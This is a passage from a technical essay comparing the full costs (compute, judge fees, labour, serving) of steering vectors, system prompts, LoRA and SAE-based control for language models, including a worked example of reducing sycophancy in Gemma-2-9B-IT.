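| 2,000 and 500 tokens | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 16,000 and 500 tokens | 0.5% | 0.1% |

For the shortest request, the steering prompt adds 68% to the FLOPs but less than 10% to the price, even without caching. Comparing methods by FLOPs therefore makes prompting look much worse than comparing them by price.

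Published savings from caching are large, but they come from long prompts. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models on long agent tasks and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. Most of the cost reduction came from caching a large system prompt. Caching more can increase the wait, as GPT-4o took 8.8% longer to produce its first token when the whole context was cached. A short steering prompt benefits most when it is part of a long system prompt that the application needs anyway. If the provider sets a minimum length for caching, a 100-token prompt may be too short to cache on its own.

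Requests don't always hit the cache. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports a hit rate of only about 15% for its requests to OpenAI. At that rate, and with the weights above, caching would reduce the average price of the steering prompt by 12% instead of 80%. The same paper says Anthropic stores cached text for five minutes by default, so a service with infrequent requests may pay the full input price nearly every time. The cache can also expire when users pause during a session. *TraceLab* (2026) studied coding-agent sessions that cost $40,431 in total, and estimated that keeping the cache through every pause would have saved at most 12.8%.

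Steering and LoRA can also prevent a server from reusing cached text. Suppose many users ask questions about the same 16,000-token document, and only some of them need steered answers. A vector applied at every token changes the keys and values in all the layers above it, so the server has to process the document once with the vector and once without. A LoRA and a steering prompt placed before the document cause the same problem. Placing the prompt after the document avoids it. Steering only the generated tokens also avoids it, but Herbster and colleagues found this less effective.

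## Fixed costs shared across many behaviours

Some costs arise once and then serve many controls. A developer can tune a training procedure on a few behaviours and reuse the settings for hundreds, or download an SAE that somebody else trained. Spreading a one-off cost in this way, or amortising it, gives

cost per control = F/S + v

where F is the cost paid once, S is the number of controls that share it and v is what each control costs on its own. If F is $1,000 and v is $5, a single control costs $1,005, but 200 controls cost $10 each. The break-even point works as it does for requests: it is the difference in F divided by the difference in v.

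Whether a method has a low amortised cost therefore depends as much on S as on F. S is also easier to get wrong, because it should count only the controls that someone needs.

### Learning the coefficient during training

Bao and colleagues use this reasoning to defend their way of training steering vectors. They train the coefficient together with the vector's direction, so they don't have to search over 14 coefficients for each vector on AxBench, but they have more training settings to tune beforehand.

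The usual procedure, which keeps the coefficient search, draws a random coefficient from a fixed set at each training step. Its four settings to tune are the number of epochs, the set of coefficients, an initial size and a learning rate. Joint training has five settings, because it needs the number of epochs and separate learning rates and initial sizes for the coefficient and the direction. With four values per setting, a full grid takes 4⁴ = 256 runs for the usual procedure and 4⁵ = 1,024 for joint training, a difference of 768. Joint training saves 14 coefficient trials per vector, so it breaks even at 768/14, or about 55 vectors. The tuning applies to one layer of one model, so all 55 vectors must be for that layer.

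This calculation assumes that a tuning run and a coefficient trial use the same amount of compute, but only the tuning run includes training a vector. If a tuning run uses k times as much compute as a trial, the break-even point becomes 768k/14, or about 55 × k vectors.

The value of k is probably well above 1. Bao and colleagues took about 1.5 minutes to train one vector on Gemma-2-2B with the ordinary objective, and up to 8 minutes with SimPO, an objective based on preferences between responses. They don't report how long a coefficient trial takes. If a trial takes ten seconds, k is 10 for the ordinary objective and 49 for the slowest SimPO runs. Testing every setting on ten concepts, as Wu and colleagues did when they tuned AxBench's methods, would make k ten times larger.

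However, few experimenters would run a full grid over five settings. The table shows how the break-even point changes with k and with the size of the search. In the last row, the experimenter tunes one setting at a time, which takes 20 runs for joint training and 16 for the usual procedure.

| Search over training settings | Extra runs | Break-even, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
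| Full grid, four values each | 768 | 55 vectors | 549 | 2,743 |
| Full grid, three values each | 162 | 12 | 116 | 579 |
| One setting at a time, four values each | 4 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from one vector to several thousand. AxBench has 500 concepts per site, so joint training would not quite break even there with a full grid and k = 10. If settings are tuned one at a time, joint training breaks even almost immediately, but this approach can miss combinations that only work together. The two learning rates are an obvious risk, because Bao and colleagues' theory requires one to fall as the other rises.

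The rival method can also save work. If it needed only five coefficients per vector instead of 14, the full grid would break even at 154 vectors with k = 1. The 768 runs are only the difference between the two procedures, so a comparison of joint training with difference-in-means, which has no training settings, would have to count all 1,024 runs.

A developer can skip all of this tuning by copying settings that Bao and colleagues have already found for the same model and layer. F is then close to zero, so joint training saves work from the first vector. Joint training can't help with difference-in-means, for which Bao and colleagues consider the coefficient search unavoidable.

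### What it took to make public SAEs

SAEs have a much larger F. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute used for the suite at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, excluding the compute used to generate labels for distillation (training a model on a larger model's outputs). It also put the figure at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which agrees with the first estimate. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so at 6N FLOP per token its training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, and 15% of its training compute is 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

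On A100s at 30% utilisation, 6.3 × 10²² FLOP would take about 187,000 GPU-hours, or about $560,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Google would have paid a different price on its own hardware, so this figure indicates only the rough scale.

FLOP counts also leave out storage. An SAE trains on a language model's activations, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) saved these to disk instead of recomputing them for each SAE. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all of it would cost about $450,000 a month, which could be comparable to the cost of the computation. Reading the data fast enough was also a problem, because training one SAE at full speed on the 9B model needs more than 1 gibibyte per second. *Gemma Scope* therefore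 had several training jobs share one stream of data, which amortised the reading across SAEs within the project.

The newer release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer and sub-layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as for the original suite, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Parameter counts can't be converted to FLOP without the number of training tokens, so these figures don't show how much the compute grew.

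### Labelling the features

Finding a feature by name requires a description of each feature, which a language model usually writes from text that activates the feature. The cost per feature is the total price of the input and output tokens, which varies widely with the model and the amount of checking.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing every feature in an SAE with about 25,000 features would cost $54 to $68 with GPT-4o-mini, depending on the style of description, and $1,088 with GPT-4o. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent tests and revises each description over four rounds. This takes 13 model calls and costs $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as writing one description without testing or revising it.

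Scoring feature explanations can cost far more than generating them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), explaining 540 features with GPT-4.1 cost about $5, and scoring the explanations cost another $45. The last column of the table below applies each rate to the more than 30 million features in Gemma Scope's main release.

| Work done for each feature | Cost per feature | Cost for 30 million features |
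|---|---|---|
| One description, GPT-4o-mini, agent study's baseline | $0.0002 | $5,300 |
| One description, GPT-4o-mini, *Semantic Regexes* | $0.002–0.003 | $65,000–82,000 |
| Four rounds of testing, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $180,000 |
| One description, GPT-4o | $0.04 | $1.3 million |
| One explanation plus scoring, GPT-4.1 | $0.09 | $2.8 million |

At the highest rate, labelling and scoring every feature would cost five times the estimated price of training the SAEs. Newer models may do the same work for less, but the cost would still depend on the amount of checking.

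Researchers can avoid some labelling by filtering the features first. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on a model of protein structure. Judging all 2,048 features of one SAE would cost about $420, or $43 after keeping only features that reappear in independently trained SAEs. But the filter adds the cost of training those other SAEs.

The number of features is also a poor value for S. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On a sample of 10 million tokens, an average of 15% of the features per layer never activated and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When the text came in longer passages, only 5% never activated, so many of the 15% weren't dead. Still, features that rarely activate are hard to label, and most of those that do activate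 are unrelated to any behaviour a developer wants to change.

Developers can pick a feature using examples of the behaviour instead of feature labels. They then need data that SAEs might seem to make unnecessary, and the method may not work better. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues selected features with the same training examples that the supervised methods received. These features had an average steering score of 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for features chosen by their public labels.

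### Who should pay for a public SAE

Saadatinia and colleagues call CircuitSteer training-free because its 38-second search for features uses no gradients, but they acknowledge that the method requires ready-made SAEs. Whether their reported cost is fair depends on how much of the SAEs' cost a user should bear.

One option is to leave the cost of training the SAEs out of the comparison. Google DeepMind has already trained them, and it spent the same amount however many developers download them. A developer choosing a method for Gemma-2-9B today can only affect future spending, so the relevant figure is the marginal cost of finding a feature, tuning the coefficient and validating the result.

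But somebody has to pay for SAEs again with every new model. If every paper counts them as free, the reported costs add up to less than the field spent, and SAE steering looks cheaper than it would be to sustain. Charging each control a share of F corrects this, but the share depends almost entirely on the choice of S. Dividing $560,000 by 30 million features gives about two cents per feature. Dividing it by the 2,000 concepts that AxBench covers across its four sites, as if the SAEs had no other use, gives $280 per concept. Neither figure is right, because many researchers use the suite only to study how models work. Some of F belongs to that research, and no obvious rule determines how much.

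A developer bears the full cost when no suitable SAE exists. Saadatinia and colleagues did not test models above 70 billion parameters because public suites with SAEs at several layers stop at 27 billion. A developer with a 70B model would first have to run it over billions of tokens to collect activations. For 4 billion tokens, the low end of the range for Gemma Scope's SAEs, this takes about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $5,000 at the earlier prices, before any SAE training or labelling. Spending that to steer one behaviour would make little sense when a difference-in-means vector needs only a few hundred forward passes.

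When a developer is choosing a method, marginal cost is the right measure if the model has public SAEs, and full cost is right if it doesn't. A share of the full cost is useful for judging whether SAE steering is worth its cost to the field, provided the paper gives S and the reason for choosing it. Charging every user of a public SAE the full cost is never right, because it counts the same training many times.

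### Supervised vectors at the same scale

Wu and colleagues claim that supervised vectors can match the scale of SAEs with better performance and at a lower cost. The training data is cheap, at about $0.008 per concept, or $4 for 500 concepts and $128 for 16,000. They also found that ReFT-r1's performance levels off above a certain number of examples, so fewer examples might be enough.

The gap between training an SAE and training separate vectors is smaller in compute. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) measured about 666 trillion FLOP to train one ReFT-r1 vector, apparently on Gemma-2-2B. At that rate, 500 vectors take about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 16,000 take about 1.1 × 10¹⁹. An SAE with 16,384 features for the same model has about 75 million weights, and training it on 4 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Running the language model over those tokens takes another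 2.1 × 10¹⁹.

If all the compute used to run the language model is attributed to one SAE, supervised vectors need less compute for up to about 34,000 concepts. If that compute is split among hundreds of SAEs at different layers, the limit falls to about 2,700. The claim that supervised vectors need less compute therefore holds for AxBench's 500 concepts but is uncertain for 16,000. The claim that they perform better holds either way, because ReFT-r1 outperforms SAEs by a wide margin on AxBench.

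FLOP may also understate what the supervised vectors require. At Bao and colleagues' 1.5 minutes per vector, training 16,000 of them one at a time would take 400 GPU-hours, and each vector would still need a coefficient. Wu and colleagues have released difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors for 16,000 concepts, so someone who counts only marginal cost should count these as zero too.

The supervised methods are also linked to SAEs through AxBench, which takes its concepts from public labels that language models wrote for Gemma Scope's features. This doesn't make the SAEs part of the cost of a supervised vector, because a developer who wants less sycophancy already knows which behaviour to target. An SAE can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, which a supervised method can't do.

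### A network that produces steering vectors

HyperSteer uses one large training run instead of training each vector separately. It is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another model. Given a description such as "references to legal terminology", it produces a steering vector. The best version also takes as input the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector differs from request to request.

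Sun and colleagues trained it on up to about 16,000 descriptions with 72 example instructions each, or roughly 1.15 million examples. That data would cost about $69 at AxBench's maximum price per example. The training run is the main part of F.

Their compute comparison holds quality fixed:

1. Train ReFT-r1 vectors for ten concepts and record the average of their best evaluation losses. This is the target.
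2. Train HyperSteer on c concepts that include those ten, until its loss on the ten, measured with unseen instructions, reaches the target.
3. Multiply the number of training steps by the average FLOP per step, then divide by c.

The result is HyperSteer's compute per concept. Sun and colleagues repeated this for values of c from 10 to 16,000 and fitted the curve

f(c) = 87.7 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c)

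in trillions of FLOP. With ten concepts, HyperSteer takes about 1,560 trillion FLOP per concept, more than twice ReFT-r1's 666. The curve crosses 666 at about 284 concepts and levels off near 88, so with thousands of concepts HyperSteer needs between a seventh and an eighth of the compute.

The crossing point is approximate. The formula F/S + v would give a curve that falls more slowly than the fitted exponential, in proportion to 1/c. With the exponential, the total compute, c × f(c), drops from about 191 to 139 quadrillion FLOP as c rises from 400 to 1,000. The drop could be real, because more varied examples may help a network reach the target in fewer steps, but it could also come from the choice of curve.

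The comparison also counts only one training run at each size and leaves out any search for HyperSteer's own settings. Equal loss on ten concepts doesn't guarantee equal steering. The steering scores come from longer training, with three passes over the data, so the figure of 88 trillion FLOP per concept doesn't measure the compute used to produce them. All the scores below are for layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, concepts seen in training | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, concepts seen in training | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
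|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, reads the user's prompt | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

Prompting needs no training on these concepts, so for prompting "seen" and "new" only indicate which test set was used. HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts from its training set but is clearly behind on new ones. The new concepts matter most for amortisation, because HyperSteer needs no examples or further training for each one, which makes v very small. On these, HyperSteer still beats ReFT-r1 vectors trained for their own concepts, although the two scores come from different test sets. This might appeal to a developer with hundreds of behaviours and no examples, but they could get better scores by writing hundreds of prompts.

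HyperSteer's best version also adds computation to every request, because its vector depends on the user's prompt and the hypernetwork has to run each time. On Gemma-2-2B, the hypernetwork has almost exactly as many parameters as the model it steers, so processing a description takes about as much arithmetic as placing the same description in the model's prompt. The server also has to keep this second model in memory. The version that takes only the description as input avoids this, since its vectors can be stored, but it scores much lower.

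### The training that makes prompting work

HyperSteer's hypernetwork starts from a copy of Gemma's weights. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, starting from random weights instead lowered the score on seen concepts after one pass over the data from 0.733 to 0.601. So part of the hypernetwork's performance comes from Gemma's pretraining, which HyperSteer's FLOP count does not include.

Prompting depends on far more earlier training. A one-line request works because the model's developers pretrained it on trillions of tokens and then tuned it to follow instructions. If Gemma Scope took 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, training the model took nearly seven times as much compute as training the SAEs, or about $3.7 million at the prices used above. None of the comparisons of steering, prompting and fine-tuning discussed here counts any of this training as a cost of prompting.

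Pretraining can be left out because all three methods start from the same model, so adding it to each total wouldn't change the differences between them. Instruction-tuning is partly shared too, because a steered model also has to follow the user's instruction to score well on AxBench.

But the methods may not benefit equally from instruction-tuning. Saadatinia and colleagues used a prompt as a baseline for four behaviours on two models. The prompt measurably reduced one behaviour with acceptable fluency on Gemma-2-2B, which was not instruction-tuned, and three on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. CircuitSteer succeeded on all four with both models. The Llama model is also larger and from a different family, so this is only weak evidence that instruction-tuning explains the difference.

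The same rule should apply to instruction-tuning and to SAEs. A researcher who charges SAE steering a share of Gemma Scope's cost should also charge prompting a share of the cost of instruction-tuning. That share would be tiny per control, because many people use the tuned model for many purposes. If the comparison counts only marginal costs, a developer who downloads an instruction-tuned model pays nothing for instruction-tuning or SAE training. A developer with only a base model would have to instruction-tune it before relying on prompts, and that cost belongs in prompting's total unless the product needs an instruction-tuned model anyway.

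## A full cost comparison for one behaviour, worked through

None of the studies discussed so far made a steering vector, a system prompt and a LoRA for the same purpose and recorded every cost. The comparison below estimates these costs for the developer who wants Gemma-2-9B-IT to be less sycophantic. It combines current prices with amounts of work that are partly measured, partly computed and partly guessed.

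It also assumes that all three controls reach the developer's target, which nobody has shown for this model.

### Prices and other inputs

In late 2026, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists an A100 with 40 GB of memory, the processor that Hundia and colleagues used, at $1.99 an hour. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the 80 GB version at $2.09 to $2.19. Most of the jobs take only minutes, so it matters that Runpod bills by the second. If a provider charged for at least an hour, every method's compute would cost about the same.

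The judge is GPT-4o-mini, as in Hundia and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* lists a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

For labour, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* gives a median wage of $67.74 an hour in 2024. Wagedex, a site that republishes official wage data, puts the May 2025 median at $140,300 a year, little changed from $140,910 in 2024. Employers also pay for benefits and office space, so the labour costs below are underestimates.

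| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | $1.99 per hour | Published price |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens | Published price |
| Wage | $67.74 per hour | Official statistic |
| Length of a question and a response | 25 and 200 tokens | Guessed |
| Time to generate 32 responses together | 7 seconds | Guessed, three times the minimum that memory speed allows |
| One judge call | 400 tokens read, 100 written | Guessed |
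| One forward pass to collect activations | 0.1 seconds | Guessed from Feng and colleagues' 0.066 seconds on an H100 |
| Utilisation when training or reading text in bulk | 30% | Guessed |
| Length of the system prompt | 100 tokens | Guessed |
| Chance that an attempt works | 80% for every method | Guessed |
| Requests served | 100,000 | Guessed |

With these inputs, generating one response costs $0.00012 of GPU time. Scoring it for sycophancy and fluency takes two judge calls and costs $0.00024. Each scored response therefore costs $0.00036, two-thirds of which is for judging.

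### The amount of work

For steering, the developer generates 128 contrastive pairs, then runs either the full sweep of 110 settings or the 15 settings at the three layers with the highest d′, using negative coefficients.

For LoRA, the developer trains only on the 128 honest responses. Five passes over 128 examples of 225 tokens each come to 144,000 training tokens. At 4N FLOP per token and 30% utilisation, one run takes about a minute, and the developer tries 12 settings. For prompting, an engineer writes ten draft prompts. The model answers the same 32 validation questions with each setting and each draft.

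The final validation is the same for all three methods. The developer runs 900 fresh questions and MMLU on both the chosen control and the unmodified model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and at a guessed 150 tokens each, running it on one version takes about seven minutes. The calculation assumes that the server caches the system prompt during validation, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every question.

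| Work | Steering, 110 settings | Steering, 15 settings | System prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses generated | 256 | 256 | 0 | 128 |
| Training runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Responses in the search | 3,520 | 480 | 320 | 384 |
| Test responses, both versions | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Judge calls | 10,640 | 4,560 | 4,240 | 4,368 |
| GPU time, including MMLU | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 22 minutes | 34 minutes |

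The 35 minutes for the full sweep are about a ninth of the five GPU-hours that Hundia and colleagues allocated. Those five hours would cost $9.95 at Lambda's price.

The working hours are all guesses.

| Task | Steering | System prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test script | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Write the code that makes the control | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Make the control work in the serving program | 6 | 0 | 0 |
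| Prepare and check examples, or write drafts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Read outputs and decide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total hours | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The first three rows are set-up work that a developer does once, and the other two recur for every behaviour. LoRA gets an extra hour for checking examples because the model learns to imitate each response, including its faults. LoRA needs no serving work because the developer merges the adapter into the model's weights.

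Steering needs six hours of serving work because the bias shortcut doesn't work directly on Gemma 2. The model normalises the output of a layer's last linear map before adding it to the activations, which would rescale a steering vector added through that map's bias. The developer therefore has to modify the serving code.

### The complete table

Each entry is marked M (measured), C (computed) or G (guessed). A computed entry can depend on guessed inputs from the tables above. The cents let readers check the sums, but the larger figures aren't accurate to the cent.

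| Term | Steering, 110 settings | Steering, 15 settings | System prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | $0.01 C | $0.01 C | $0 C | $0.03 C |
| Data | $0.06 C | $0.06 C | $0.03 C | $0.05 C |
| Search | $1.27 C | $0.17 C | $0.12 C | $0.50 C |
| Validation | $1.11 C | $1.11 C | $1.11 C | $1.11 C |
| Subtotal without labour | $2.45 | $1.35 | $1.26 | $1.69 |
| Failed attempts | $34.21 G | $33.93 G | $33.91 G | $50.95 G |
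| Engineering time | $812.88 G | $812.88 G | $270.96 G | $541.92 G |
| Running cost, 100,000 requests | $0 M | $0 M | $1.06 C | $0 C |
| Total | $849.54 | $848.16 | $307.19 | $594.56 |
| Quality reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The data row includes the cost of questions written by GPT-4o-mini, about $0.00003 each. LoRA's derivation cost is one training run, and the other 11 runs count as search cost.

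An 80% success rate means one failure for every four successes, so the failed-attempts row adds a quarter of the cost of one failed attempt. The calculation assumes the developer notices a failure at the end of the search, before paying for validation. A failure therefore wastes the data, derivation, search and recurring hours, and nearly all of its cost is labour.

Only the zeros for steering's running cost are based on a direct measurement. Herbster and colleagues made that measurement on a 70B model answering one request at a time.

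### The ranking under three boundaries

If we count only derivation, prompting is free, a steering vector costs one cent and a LoRA costs three. A paper could truthfully report that the LoRA costs three times as much as the vector or that it takes five times as many FLOP, but the difference in price is two cents.

The second boundary also includes data, search and validation. Prompting is still the cheapest, at $1.26, but whether steering is cheaper than LoRA now depends on the search. LoRA costs $1.69, while steering costs $1.35 with 15 settings and $2.45 with the full sweep.

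The judge's fees explain that fall. Full-sweep steering needs 10,640 judge calls and LoRA needs 4,368, a difference of about 75 cents. GPU time is nearly the same for both, at about 35 minutes with validation included. A paper that reported GPU-hours but left out the fees for an outside judge would make the two methods look equal in cost.

Validation is the largest cost for prompting, LoRA and the shorter steering search. It accounts for 88% of prompting's subtotal, so eliminating the cost of finding the prompt would save only 15 cents.

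When every cost is included, prompting costs $307, LoRA $595 and steering about $850. Steering is now the most expensive with either search, because its 12 hours of work cost far more than any of the computing in the table. Data, derivation, search and validation make up 0.3% of the total for full-sweep steering.

Prompting therefore comes first under all three boundaries, while steering moves between second and last.

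### Changing the number of behaviours

A developer who controls several behaviours can reuse the set-up work. The next table gives the total cost per behaviour, with 100,000 requests for each.

| Behaviours | Steering, 15 settings | System prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $848 | $307 | $595 |
| 5 | $306 | $199 | $324 |
| 50 | $184 | $174 | $263 |

Steering takes five hours longer to set up than LoRA, but LoRA takes an hour longer for each behaviour, or an hour and a quarter counting failures. The total times are therefore equal at five behaviours, or at four counting failures, and steering takes less time beyond that.

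The cost of steering also approaches that of prompting as the number of behaviours grows. With these inputs, steering would become cheaper at about 570 behaviours, but small differences in labour time make that number unreliable. At 50 behaviours, the remaining gap is $10, the cost of nine minutes of work. The gap doubles if making good contrastive pairs takes nine minutes longer than writing ten prompts, and disappears if it takes nine minutes less. No published figure on working hours is precise enough to show which method is cheaper.

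### Changing the number of requests

Reading a 100-token system prompt takes about 19 milliseconds at 30% utilisation, which costs $10.60 per million requests. Steering and a merged LoRA add no time or cost per request, so after enough requests the savings exceed their higher one-off costs.

The number of requests needed to break even with prompting depends on which costs are counted. Without labour, steering with 15 settings becomes cheaper than prompting after about 8,500 requests, and LoRA does after about 40,000. With labour, LoRA takes 27 million requests and steering takes 51 million. A service with a million requests a day would reach LoRA's break-even point in a month. If the server caches the prompt, prompting's extra cost falls to roughly 50 cents per million requests and the break-even point rises to about 600 million.

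Small side effects can outweigh these differences. If a steering hook added 5 milliseconds to every decoding step for a batch of 32 requests, the delay would cost $17 per million requests, more than the uncached prompt.

Response length also affects cost. Herbster and colleagues found that strong fixed-coefficient steering towards compassion lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. For the developer here, a method that made responses 10% longer would add about $12 per million requests. Any of the three methods could lengthen responses, since polite disagreement may take more words than agreement. A developer with heavy traffic should therefore measure response length before considering the computation that a vector or prompt adds.

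### Changing the success rate

Hundia and colleagues' vectors from the last token of the response worked only one time in three. At that rate, steering's total would rise from $848 to $1,086. If steering always worked, the total would fall to $814, still well above LoRA's $595.

The cost ranking for a single behaviour stays the same even if success rates change a lot. LoRA would cost more than steering does at an 80% success rate only if LoRA worked less than 40% of the time, and prompting would cost more than LoRA only if prompting worked less than 30% of the time.

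These thresholds apply only if some prompt can reach the target. If none can, the developer has to use another method whatever it costs, so whether prompting can work at all for this behaviour matters more than its average success rate.

### Changing the wage and the hours

O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* lists the lowest-paid tenth of these researchers at $38.78 an hour or less and the highest-paid tenth at $111.60 or more. At $38.78, the totals are $177 for prompting, $341 for LoRA and $486 for steering with 15 settings. At $111.60, they are $505, $978 and $1,396. The order is the same because changing the wage changes all three totals in nearly the same proportion. Steering would become cheaper than LoRA only if the wage fell to about 11 cents an hour.

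The comparison also depends on the number of hours, especially the six hours of serving work. If the developer's serving program already accepts steering vectors, steering costs $442, which is less than LoRA. The two cost the same when the serving work takes about two and a quarter hours. Whether steering or LoRA is cheaper for one behaviour therefore depends mostly on how much work it takes to serve steering vectors, which papers on steering seldom discuss.

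A coding agent could change the order in the same way. If it cut the set-up hours by 90%, the totals would be about $185 for prompting, $239 for steering and $290 for LoRA, plus the agent's fees. Steering has the most set-up work, so its total falls the most. It becomes cheaper than LoRA once the agent saves about three-quarters of the set-up hours, provided that an engineer can check the serving code quickly.

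### Changing the search, the judge and the processor

Using d′ to choose three layers saves $1.10 per search, about the cost of one minute of an engineer's time. This saving makes steering cheaper than LoRA when the comparison excludes labour, but it barely changes the full cost.

The judge's price can change this conclusion. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. That makes a judge call 75 times as expensive as with GPT-4o-mini, assuming that Astra also writes only 100 tokens. Without labour, the methods would then cost:

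- $39 for prompting
- $40 for LoRA
- $42 for steering with 15 settings
- $97 for steering with the full sweep

LoRA now costs less than even the shorter steering search, because its search needs 384 scored responses and steering needs 480. The layer shortcut is worth using because it saves $55, or about 50 minutes of work. OpenAI's batch service halves Astra's price, and a developer can screen settings with a cheap judge and keep the expensive one for the final test. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, costs less than GPT-4o-mini, at $0.10 and $0.50.

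The choice of processor hardly changes the cost. Lambda charges $4.29 an hour for a single H100 of the faster type, about 2.2 times its price for the A100. The H100's memory is faster by about the same factor, so generating text would cost roughly the same on either. Training could cost about a third less on the H100, which would save 13 cents on the 12 LoRA runs.

### Which inputs decide the result

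For a single behaviour, whether steering or LoRA costs less depends on the hours spent on code and integration. Each control's share of those hours shrinks as the number of behaviours grows. Prompting remains the cheapest option unless it can't reach the target, or the service handles tens of millions of requests without caching the prompt.

If a developer pays for labour, the GPU price, the FLOP used for derivation and the wage don't change how the methods rank by cost. The layer search matters only when the comparison excludes labour or the judge is expensive.

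The subtotal without labour is the better guide for a researcher who already has working code for all three methods and runs hundreds of behaviours without supervision. The number of settings and the judge's price then matter most. Many published comparisons come from researchers in roughly this position, which may be why they consider compute but say little about integration. Their results don't transfer to a developer who has to build and deploy one control.

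### What a paper would have to report

Hundia and colleagues report more of the necessary figures than most researchers do. They name the processor and give the quality reached at each layer, and a reader can work out the number of settings, responses and planned judge calls. But they report allocated hours rather than measured ones, and they leave out the cost of the training pairs they abandoned. They also retried judge calls up to three times when they couldn't read the score, but they don't say how often this happened.

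To let a reader rebuild the table with different prices or a different boundary, a paper would have to give these figures for every method:

- *Settings tried:* the number of layers, coefficients, prompt drafts or training configurations, including those left out of the results.
- *Generations and judge calls:* the number made for data, search and validation separately, with average token counts and retries.
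- *Hardware and hours:* the type and number of processors, the measured time for each stage and the batch size. Working hours belong here too, even as a rough estimate.
- *Attempts abandoned:* how many controls the researchers tried to make, how many passed, and at what stage they gave up on the rest.
- *Artefacts reused:* any SAE, vector library, dataset, serving code or tuned settings from earlier work, and whether the reported cost includes them.
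- *Quality reached:* the score on fresh questions at the chosen setting, its uncertainty, the side effects, and the score of the unmodified model.
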